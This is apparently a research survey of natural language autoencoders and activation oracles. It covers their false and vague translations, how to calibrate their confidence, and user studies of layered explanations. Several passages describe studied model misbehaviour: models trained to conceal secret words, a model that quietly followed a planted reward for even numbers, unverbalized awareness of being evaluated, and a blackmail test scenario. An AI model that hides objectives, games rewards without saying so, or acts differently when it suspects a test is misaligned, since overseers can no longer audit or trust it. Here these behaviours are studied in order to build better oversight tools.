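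Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the translation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy points north-east, the words "east or west" improve the estimate by ruling out north. The verbaliser can therefore earn a reward for narrowing the options without guessing a specific answer. That may be why it invents less, although Lek and colleagues leave the cause open.

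| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA → Flow-NLA | Writing defects per translation | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 97.6% → 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 96.2% → 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 96.0% → 95.4% |

This is a clear improvement and loses little information, but even the best of these translators produces more unsupported claims than supported ones.

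### Fewer false claims, vaguer text

A more obvious remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and several possible continuations, then scored each translation for accuracy. That score became part of the verbaliser's reward.

Using the reward throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly because the translations became less specific. One source text announced a university's Korean language event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which contains nothing false but gives a reader very little information. The verbaliser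 became vague even though the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for empty statements.

Bazzani and Mossing got a better result by adding the reward only for the last 50 rounds, after 500 rounds of normal training. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially, while the vagueness score from an AI judge rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the model's activations.

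Vagueness is also a problem for activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) tested the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on reasoning about geometry, physics, logic and similar subjects. An AI judge classed 49.4% of its answers to 77 probes as vague or generic. An answer that the model is "unsure about its calculation" fits almost any point in almost any maths problem, so the reader can't disprove it or learn anything from it.

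The oracle often made up answers to questions that required specific details. The researchers had Qwen do arithmetic without writing any working and asked the oracle what the answer would be. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

Some of the oracle's correct answers are also less impressive than they look, because it can often answer a question by recovering the text near the activation, which the reader could have read directly. Much of its training consists of predicting that text. Jakkli and colleagues call this "text inversion" and designed a test to rule it out. They gave Qwen some problems with all the necessary information and some with a key fact missing, then found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear word for word in the reasoning for either kind. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle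 gave the same classification whether the problem was complete or missing a fact, and it never identified the missing fact.

Oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. When Jakkli and colleagues shifted Qwen's activations slightly towards the concept of pirates, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in Qwen's writing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, have since changed the training data to discourage text inversion, which led to modest but significant reductions in both vagueness and invention.

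### Translating a longer stretch at once

An NLA normally translates one token's activation from one layer. Bazzani and Mossing widened this in both directions, again with Qwen3-8B.

They used more layers because some information is easier to find at a different depth. They tested models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of these, the ordinary NLA found the word more reliably in an early layer's activation, even though it was trained only on layer 24. They built a version that takes in activations from 28 layers at once but still rebuilds only layer 24. It recovered those secret words better than the ordinary NLA and did about as well or better on the other tests.

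To cover more tokens, they averaged the activations across windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens and translated each average. For a 15,000-token trace, one translation per 64 tokens would cut the translations from 4.5 million tokens to about 70,000, and one per 256 tokens would cut them to about 18,000. Even 18,000 tokens is longer than the trace, but a program could condense that much more easily than 4.5 million.

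The window width works as a zoom level, and the best width depends on what the reader is looking for. The secret word showed up most often at the very start of the model's reply. Wider windows made it steadily harder to find because each token makes up less of the average, only 1/64 in a 64-token window.

Bazzani and Mossing found a different pattern for fabrications. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Translations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, with phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging across the passage kept that shared content and cancelled out some of what was peculiar to each token. Wider windows therefore revealed the fabrication more often, until the window grew longer than the invented passage and the signal weakened.

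The researchers also trained a version on a mixture of window widths, which lost less at the wide settings. But averaging inherently dilutes signals, a problem similar to the one in Pad's calendar, where notes vanished as the user zoomed out. A reader who starts with the 256-token view and zooms in only where something looks odd could miss a signal on a single token. A display would work better if it combined the wide view with a few single-token translations at places known to be informative, such as the start of a reply.

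### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Because the source text can't settle claims about the model's plans or beliefs, researchers can test these claims by changing the described plan or belief in the model and seeing whether its behavior changes to match.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about a carrot, where the translation for Opus 4.6 had mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the second line. They edited the translation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited text into activations. Subtracting one from the other gave a direction, Δ, that represented the edit. They then added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

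new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of the activation. From α = 0.5 upwards, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One neat result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some results were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

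The experiment shows that the direction affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the translation had found a *plan*, because the edit contained the word "mouse" and may have just made that word more likely. A more precise test is to replace the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

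A second experiment avoids the problem of the planted word. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the translation at one token in that line and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a push in a random direction did. The edit contained no odd number, so it seems to have acted on something earlier than the choice of number. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Opus 4.6.

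### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a high reconstruction score is no evidence that a translation explains anything. In their example, a translation describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first description identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second describes what the activation does, and it could be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

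They contrast this with an older experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and researchers believed it had reached this answer through an internal representation of Texas. When they suppressed that representation and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this test could have shown that.

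Zhang and Turner had already, in effect, tested the argument directly. They gave a Qwen2.5-7B NLA a warm start on entirely implausible statements about what the model was thinking. After training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. FVE alone would hardly have distinguished it from an NLA whose statements made sense. An ordinary NLA's text must therefore be plausible largely because of its warm start on Claude's guesses.

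Truth could still make a difference within an ordinary NLA, because Zhang and Turner's reconstructor had learned to interpret implausible statements, and one trained on sensible text might handle them badly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from Opus 4.6 translations, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, although the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the text and true claims are the closest on average. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the source text. Nobody has run the deletion test on claims about what an activation does.

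The rhyme and reward experiments look like better counterexamples, since changing the description changed the behavior. Šekrst and Geld accept the results but note that the test consisted of pushing the activation, and the reconstruction score played no part in it. They also argue that pushing the activation towards "penalised" may work much like adding a sentence to the prompt. The result shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that "belief" is the right word for what the activation holds.

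They are right on the narrow point that a high FVE doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. Bazzani and Mossing's runs on Qwen3-8B provide further evidence. Results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the translations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem and worse at revealing when a book was written. Training was apparently replacing information useful to an auditor with information that helped reconstruction.

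Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat reconstruction as proof either, and they confirmed their main findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that other methods are least available for hidden motives and beliefs, where people most want a translation. They propose three conditions for using a translation: some claims about what an activation does should be tested against the model's behavior, identifying claims and characterising claims should appear in separate fields, and the known rate of false claims should accompany the translation. Testing should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

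The separate fields would be easy to build into a display. For the archivist's footbridge, "1907, 1911, opening date" would go in one field, and "recalls a newspaper report" would go in another, labeled as untested. Some phrases, such as "weighing 1907 against 1911", will be hard to sort because they both name the content and describe a process. Šekrst and Geld suggest testing claims about process with the rhyme method, which involves editing the claim and, if the rebuilt activation changes, pushing the model in the direction of that change to see what it does. The method works about half the time, so a success can support a claim, but a failure would be very weak evidence against it.

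### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A translation that explains a model's behavior should help someone predict what the model will do when circumstances change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a large scale with the models Gemma-3-27B-IT and Qwen3-8B.

They looked for odd behavior in replies to mostly real user prompts. In one case, Gemma had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

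The researchers used thousands of experiments like this to build a set of claims, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit had shifted the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the shift was 15 points or less. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

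None of the tools improved accuracy, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim would get a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. On Gemma's 1,294 claims, access to a tool changed this figure by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and the settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The overall result was the same with Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. The researchers also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to look for better ways of using the tools, but it found none.

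The predictor did use the translations. In the randomNum case, the NLA described the model as generating a number "between min and max", which pointed towards the right answer. But on other claims the tools missed what mattered or pointed the wrong way, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The translations nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behavior, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but they rarely connected the two. Among the claims where the edit did change the behavior, the NLA's output explicitly stated that one thing caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. This is largely what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

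Translations might still be useful as a source of ideas to test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that too. They gave two Claude models trained before the NLA paper came out a description of the behavior in four of its case studies, without the causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the model's first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested. For the switch from English to Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in nine attempts out of ten. Still, a translation could help someone decide which of three guesses to investigate, even if it contains no new idea.

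The researchers discuss the test's limits in an accompanying article. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, and a more elaborate behavior might leave clearer traces in the activations. People also use translations to learn what a model represented at a given moment, which is a different question from what caused its behavior. The researchers advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence only.

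How much a translation adds also depends on how much the reader can get from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from translations of its own activations than from the text, so the translations revealed information that Qwen could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen with the translations. Karvonen and colleagues used similarly strong models as predictors, which may have left little for a translation to add. People without the time or skill to get as much from a long transcript might gain more from translations, or might just be misled more often, but neither test included people.

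## Tests of whether a translator's confidence can be trusted

An interface that marks a translation "80% reliable" needs a basis for that figure. An NLA already produces a reconstruction score with every translation, but this is a poor candidate. The score describes the whole text, while a reader usually wants to know about one claim in it. It can also mislead, since unsupported claims became more common as the score rose in the training runs by Lek and colleagues. That pattern holds across stages of training, not necessarily across individual translations, but a developer who picked the stage with the best score would have tended to pick one with more unsupported claims.

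Researchers have had more success measuring how strongly the translator favors its answer. Most of this work uses activation oracles because they can give one-word answers that are clearly right or wrong.

### How an oracle reads an activation

The usual way to train an oracle comes from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The oracle and the model under study are the same chat model with different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change its behavior. The oracle's adapter learns from about a million examples, each pairing saved activations with a desired output. That output may be an answer to a question about hidden instructions, a classification, or the text around the saved activations.

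Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, set out what happens when someone asks a question. The model under study reads a prompt, and a program saves its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle receives a separate prompt, which names the layer, contains ten placeholder tokens and ends with the question. Early in the oracle's own processing, the program adds one saved activation at each placeholder:

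new activation = r + s × ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

Here r is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, h is the saved activation, and s is a strength setting, normally 1. The program rescales h to the length of r without changing its direction. Suppose r is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h is (0, 200). The rescaled h is (0, 5), and adding it to r with s at 1 gives (3, 9). Without rescaling, the sum would be (3, 204), far outside the oracle's usual range. The oracle then generates its answer as any chat model would, without access to the text given to the other model.

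This is the same arithmetic that pushed Claude Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" towards "mouse", used for a different purpose. An oracle therefore answers while its internals are being altered, so it was unclear whether methods for measuring confidence in ordinary models would still work.

### Twenty secret words

Torrielli and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. They used twenty copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, such as "moon", "blue" or "rock", without ever saying it. A copy read a message such as "Hint me", and the oracle then had to answer a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Combining 20 words, 100 messages and 3 questions gave each method 6,000 samples per oracle. The four oracles were for two Qwen and two Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

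The correct answers in the game are known, and the secret word never appears in the text, so an oracle can't find it by reconstructing that text. Without the activations, an oracle would get the same input for all twenty words and could be right at most one time in twenty. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples, depending on the oracle and the method. Some words were much harder than others, and the hard words differed between oracles. With ordinary sampling, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%, while the Gemma-3-27B oracle found "rock" 59% of the time.

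The researchers compared five sources of confidence:

- *Answer probability* is the probability the oracle gave to its answer as it wrote it. For a word of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, that is 0.72.
- *Agreement* is the share of the most common answer when the oracle answers the same question twenty times with some randomness.
- *A stated number* is the oracle's reply when asked how confident it is on a scale of 0 to 100.
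- *Verbal labels* run from "very low" to "very high". The oracle doesn't write freely, and the researchers measure the probability it gives to each label.
- *Candidate scoring* tries each of the twenty words as the answer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct:

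ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 90%, and 45 of those 60 (75%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 30%, and 14 of them (35%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

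A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so Torrielli and colleagues also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

| Method | Answers correct | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
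|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Verbal labels (probability of "very high") | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. The confidence number an oracle states is useless, though it would be the easiest measure to put in an interface. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right.

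The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave one right answer and one wrong answer for a model hiding "blue", and stated 100% confidence in both. Agreement across 20 samples was 75% for the right answer, where 15 samples matched, and 10% for the wrong one, where the most common answer came up only twice.

The 75% figure is itself imprecise, because it comes from only twenty samples and can only move in steps of five percentage points. If an oracle had exactly a 75% chance of giving a certain answer each time, it would give that answer 13 to 17 times in about 80% of such batches, so the display could easily read 65% one time and 85% the next. "15 of 20 samples" would be a more accurate label than "75%", because it shows how small the sample is and doesn't imply that the answer has a 75% chance of being right.

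Of the verbal labels, "very high" was the most likely on nearly every sample, so a reader would learn nothing from seeing only the most likely label. But the probability of that label varied, and on the two largest models it was the best calibrated of the five methods. On Qwen3-8B it was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.43.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the auditor already has:

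| What the auditor has | Method |
|---|---|
| A list of the possible answers | Candidate scoring |
| No list, but a few questions with known answers | Agreement, with its randomness tuned on those questions |
| No list, but many questions with known answers | Tuned agreement, or answer probability rescaled to fit |
| Neither | Agreement at the standard setting |

Candidate scoring works well because free answers leave out much of the information the oracle has extracted. Almost every wrong free answer named none of the twenty words, and the oracles instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On those samples, candidate scoring found the right word 32% to 48% of the time. Generic words take probability away from the secret word, and restricting the answer to a list removes them. If an auditor keeps only the more confident half of the answers, candidate scoring is right at least 90%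 of the time with every oracle.

The list has to include the correct answer, though. The scores always add up to 1, so one candidate will score highest even if none is correct. The archivist with the footbridge could ask an oracle to choose between 1907 and 1911, but if the activation held 1909, the display would still divide all the confidence between the two wrong years.

Without a list, agreement depends heavily on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the samples are. At a low temperature, nearly all the samples match, whether or not they are right. On Gemma-2-9B, the ECE was 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.04 at 1.75. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across the oracles. Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on some words with known answers, and five words were enough to get close to the best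 result. With no known answers, 1.0 is the safest choice among the free-text methods, since its ECE never rose above 0.18. Ten samples give most of the benefit of twenty.

With more known answers, an auditor can fit a curve that converts raw scores into realistic ones. Rescaled answer probability does about as well as agreement among twenty answers, and needs only one. But rescaling can make a useless score look good. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the calibration error (ECE) of the oracle's stated confidence from 0.58 to about 0.01, in effect by replacing nearly every "100" with the oracle's overall accuracy. The AUROC stayed near 0.5, because this kind of rescaling can't move right answers above wrong ones in the ranking.

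Rescaling also transfers imperfectly to new words. When the researchers fitted the curve for answer probability on half of the Qwen3-8B samples and tested it on the other half, which involved the same twenty words, the ECE was about 0.02. When they fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE was about 0.13. The second test is closer to a real audit, although it still used the same question.

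An auditor searching for a hidden objective usually has neither a list nor known answers. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest and most important case. They argue that a good ranking then matters more than an accurate percentage, because the auditor will check the most confident answers by hand anyway. Answer probability and agreement both provide a usable ranking without known answers, although the ranking was fairly weak on Gemma-2-9B.

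### Showing only the answers that recur

Another option is to hide inconsistent answers instead of showing a confidence number. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in a similar secret-word game and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. The filter raised the share of answers that were correct from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer.

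Out of 1,000 questions, the filter shows 194 answers, about 183 of them right and 11 wrong. It leaves 806 questions blank, including roughly 280 that the oracle would have answered correctly. This works well for a reader who wants a few reliable leads. But a reader who takes a blank to mean that the model is hiding nothing would often be mistaken, so the display needs to show "no stable answer" instead of an empty space.

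Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the oracle makes every time. The oracle that kept answering 10 or 12 to arithmetic problems could have given the same answer in every sample. Bauer and colleagues similarly found that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. On one set of questions about sycophancy, meaning whether a model was just telling the user what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, but it would have looked certain if all twenty samples had been "No".

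The probabilities behind the oracle's answers were still informative. When Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. The oracle favoured "No" less strongly when the true answer was yes. The forum version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" could move the accuracy by 20 points but left the AUROC relatively stable. For yes-or-no questions, a display would do better to show how strongly the oracle favours an answer, compared with other cases, than to show the answer itself.

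### Evidence for one claim in a longer text

An NLA's text is not a response to a particular question, so a display would have to show confidence separately for each claim in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two signals that could be used for this on claims about the source text, which they could check.

One signal of a claim's reliability is how often it recurs in translations of nearby tokens. Researchers translated the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the nine earlier translations contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The count is easy to display, for instance as "also at 6 of the 9 previous tokens", and requires no extra model.

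But true claims don't always recur. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran Anthropic's released NLAs on twelve models that each concealed a word. The word appeared in the translations at only 14% to 27% of positions. A display that showed only claims repeated across most neighbouring tokens would have left the word out. In the similar test by Bazzani and Mossing, the mentions clustered at the start of the reply.

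A comparison with similar models worked better in that experiment. At positions where the text was identical for all the models, the translations named a model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. So a mention at one position in eight can be good evidence if such mentions are normally much rarer. A wrong claim can also recur, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbaliser translates them all, so it may well mistranslate several in the same way.

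The other signal is the deletion test, which measures how much worse the rebuilt activation becomes without a given claim:

contribution of a claim = error without the claim − error with it

Suppose the reconstructor's error is 0.20 with the full translation and rises to 0.23 when "the line will end in rabbit" is removed. That claim contributes 0.03. If removing "a white jacket" leaves the error at 0.20, that claim contributes nothing and looks suspect. True claims contributed more on average, but individual transcripts were so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". It can be used to compare large groups of claims, but marking a single sentence green or red would require a much stronger verifier.

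Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried a stricter version on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replacing claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them, like changing "in Boston" to "in Denver". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the original translations scored 0.84. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The reconstructor was relying on the gist of the translation rather than on most of its details.

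The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses a lot. In a control where the activation definitely contained a certain topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time, so a claim that fails the test may still be true.

A claim that passes may also be false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose contents were known exactly, and in all five ordinary runs the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor depended on false wording. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbaliser mostly did not respond to the coded wording but still responded to true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their NLAs for Claude, so the problem may be uncommon in practice. Still, a claim that two independent reconstructors depend on deserves more trust than one that only the verbaliser's own training partner depends on.

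Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study together with small extra predictors, which keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A separate probe can then check the translation's claims about those facts. On Pythia-160M, the probe scored true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. It also remained reliable when Dingeto edited false translations to improve their reconstruction score. This is the most convincing check on single claims so far, but Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and the method covers only facts chosen before training.

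### Paragraphs and beliefs

The good results for agreement come from a game with one-word answers, and agreement is harder to measure when the answer is a paragraph. Two samples of "blue" obviously match, but it is less clear whether "planning to rhyme with rabbit" matches "expects a joke about a rabbit". Another model has to judge, and its mistakes affect the confidence score. Torrielli and colleagues chose the secret-word game partly to avoid this problem.

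Agreement may also favour vague claims. Twenty translations of a maths problem might all mention "uncertainty about the calculation" but differ on which step is uncertain. The vague claim would score 100% and a more useful claim naming the step perhaps 20%, so a filter would keep only the vague claim, which nobody can check.

A single number for the whole paragraph doesn't solve this. If a translation makes eight claims and each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, but neither figure shows which claim to doubt. A translation can also be useful despite its mistakes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests translations by whether they help a monitor pick the right account of a model's state from several candidates. A translation with several false claims can pass if its true claims distinguish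 the right account from the others. A display could reasonably have a score for the translation's usefulness and separate marks for its claims, but it should not present one as the other.

Claims about what a model believes are even harder to check, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any translation mentioned a test. As expected, flags were more common in test scenarios than in real use, and they rose and fell when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. More realistic prompts produced the same number of flags or fewer.

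The size of the rate still means little. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, and the researchers say the rule of flagging a response if any of 50 translations mentions a test is arbitrary. If each translation had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 40% of responses would be falsely flagged with fifty tokens, and about 10% with ten. The method can also undercount. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the translations picked this up less often than reading the response did. The 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage, and even translations right next to it did not mention a test.

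Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show some internal state responding to the manipulations, but point out that none of the experiments checks whether the verbaliser describes that state correctly. For example, a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks might respond in much the same way as a belief about being tested.

Researchers can get closer to having known answers by building a model for the purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this and asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment". The researchers compare the scores of the two words and ask in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever word came last. This is candidate scoring with a list of two, so the oracle has to favour one word even if the model holds neither belief. A scale fitted to such a model may also not suit an ordinary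 one, since a scale fitted to ten secret words did not fully carry over to ten others.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure only to compare conditions. Designers following this advice would replace a label such as "20% aware of testing" with a comparison. For example, the interface could show that translations of this response mention a test more often than translations of ordinary conversations do, and give both rates and the number of tokens sampled.

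## Experiments on revealing explanations in layers

Only experiments with people can show whether readers benefit from having an explanation one click away. Few researchers have run such experiments, and most of the studies are small. Participants used an emotion meter, recommenders and a simple classifier, but none read a translation of an activation. Most of the studies asked for opinions, a few tested understanding, and hardly any checked whether people made more correct decisions.

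### An emotion meter that shows its workings

Springer and Whittaker (2019), in *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency*, built a web page called the E-meter. The user types at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience, and a gauge moves towards green for positive writing or red for negative. Its linear regression essentially gives each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights of the words typed. The weights came from 6,249 diary-style entries whose writers had rated their own moods. On a scale of 0 to 100, the predictions were off by about 16 points on average.

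One version of the E-meter showed only the gauge, while the other also colored each word according to its weight. This extra layer was faithful to the model, because the model added up those same weights. Translations of activations are a harder case, because the layer a reader opens may contain confabulations. E-meter users also had a rare advantage in judging the system, because they already knew how they felt.

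Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people online and kept 74 after screening their written answers. Before using the E-meter, participants watched animations of both versions, with Latin filler text so that they could not react to particular words. They expected the version with colored words to be more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average, against 4.24 for the gauge alone. One participant said that seeing how the system reached its answer made it seem more reliable.

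Everyone then used both versions, with half starting on each. Afterwards, ratings of accuracy and trust did not differ significantly, and preferences split evenly, with 37 people choosing each version. Both versions ran on the same model, so participants were right to stop expecting a difference. The small initial advantage disappeared but did not become a disadvantage.

The participants' comments suggest why. Thirteen people found the coloring distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. The coloring also exposed mistakes. One participant's most negative thought was in the word "isolated", but the E-meter marked it as unimportant, and the participant "couldn't get past that". The gauge alone would have hidden this mistake. Among the people who chose the gauge alone, 24% said they preferred it because it considered the context of their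 writing, although it did not do this.

This experiment measured only opinions. With 74 people using both versions, it would usually have detected a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so a large effect on trust is unlikely. The proposed explanations for the results are less certain, because they come from free-text comments and the researchers did not test them separately.

Springer and Whittaker also interviewed twelve students and analysed ten of the interviews. Half the students saw the colors as they wrote, and the rest saw them only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several wanted to see just the few words that mattered most. Some were puzzled that the E-meter treated "I" as slightly negative, though other research does link frequent use of "I" to low mood. Others counted the green and red words and objected when the gauge didn't match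 their count. One of them eventually worked out that a single word, "upset", outweighed many mildly positive ones. Another student, after opening the colored view, tried to press the button again, hoping for further explanation.

That last student inspired the paper's main proposal. The E-meter would start with the gauge alone. The first press of the button would add a sentence explaining that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words. The second would highlight the most influential words, the third would highlight more, and further presses could bring up descriptions of the data and the model. The design is sensible, but the researchers drew it from the interviews and did not test it.

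### Understanding the method and judging the answer

Springer (2019), in *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, a doctoral dissertation, reports two further experiments with the E-meter. In one, 41 people used either the gauge alone or the version with colored words. They rated how positive their writing was, how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, and how accurate they found the system. Springer called the gap between the first two ratings "expectation violation" and fitted this equation to the results:

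perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap − 1.41 × detail + 1.06 × gap × detail

Here "detail" is 1 for people who saw the colored words and 0 for people who did not. When the E-meter agreed with the writer (a gap of 0), the equation gives a perceived accuracy of 7.0 for the gauge alone and 5.6 with the colors. With a gap of 2, it gives 3.5 for the gauge alone and 4.2 with the colors. The colored words therefore lowered people's opinion of the E-meter when it agreed with them and raised their opinion when the gap was large.

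Writers are the best available judges of their own mood, so a large gap between their assessment and the E-meter's usually means that the E-meter was wrong. Among people with the gauge alone, the correlation between the gap and perceived accuracy was −0.90, so their opinions closely followed how well the system had done. Among people with the colored words, it was only −0.18, which was not distinguishable from zero. Seeing the workings seems to have made people more forgiving of bad answers and harder on good ones. Springer concludes that detail reassures people whose expectations the system has violated, but this effect is unhelpful to someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

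In defense of the colored words, one bad answer is weak evidence of a system's general accuracy, and people who saw the workings may have been judging the method as a whole. One of them wrote that the E-meter had got several words wrong but had done a good job overall. The result also needs repeating before anyone builds on it, because the groups were small, with 23 and 18 people, and both the gap and the perceived accuracy came from the participants' own ratings.

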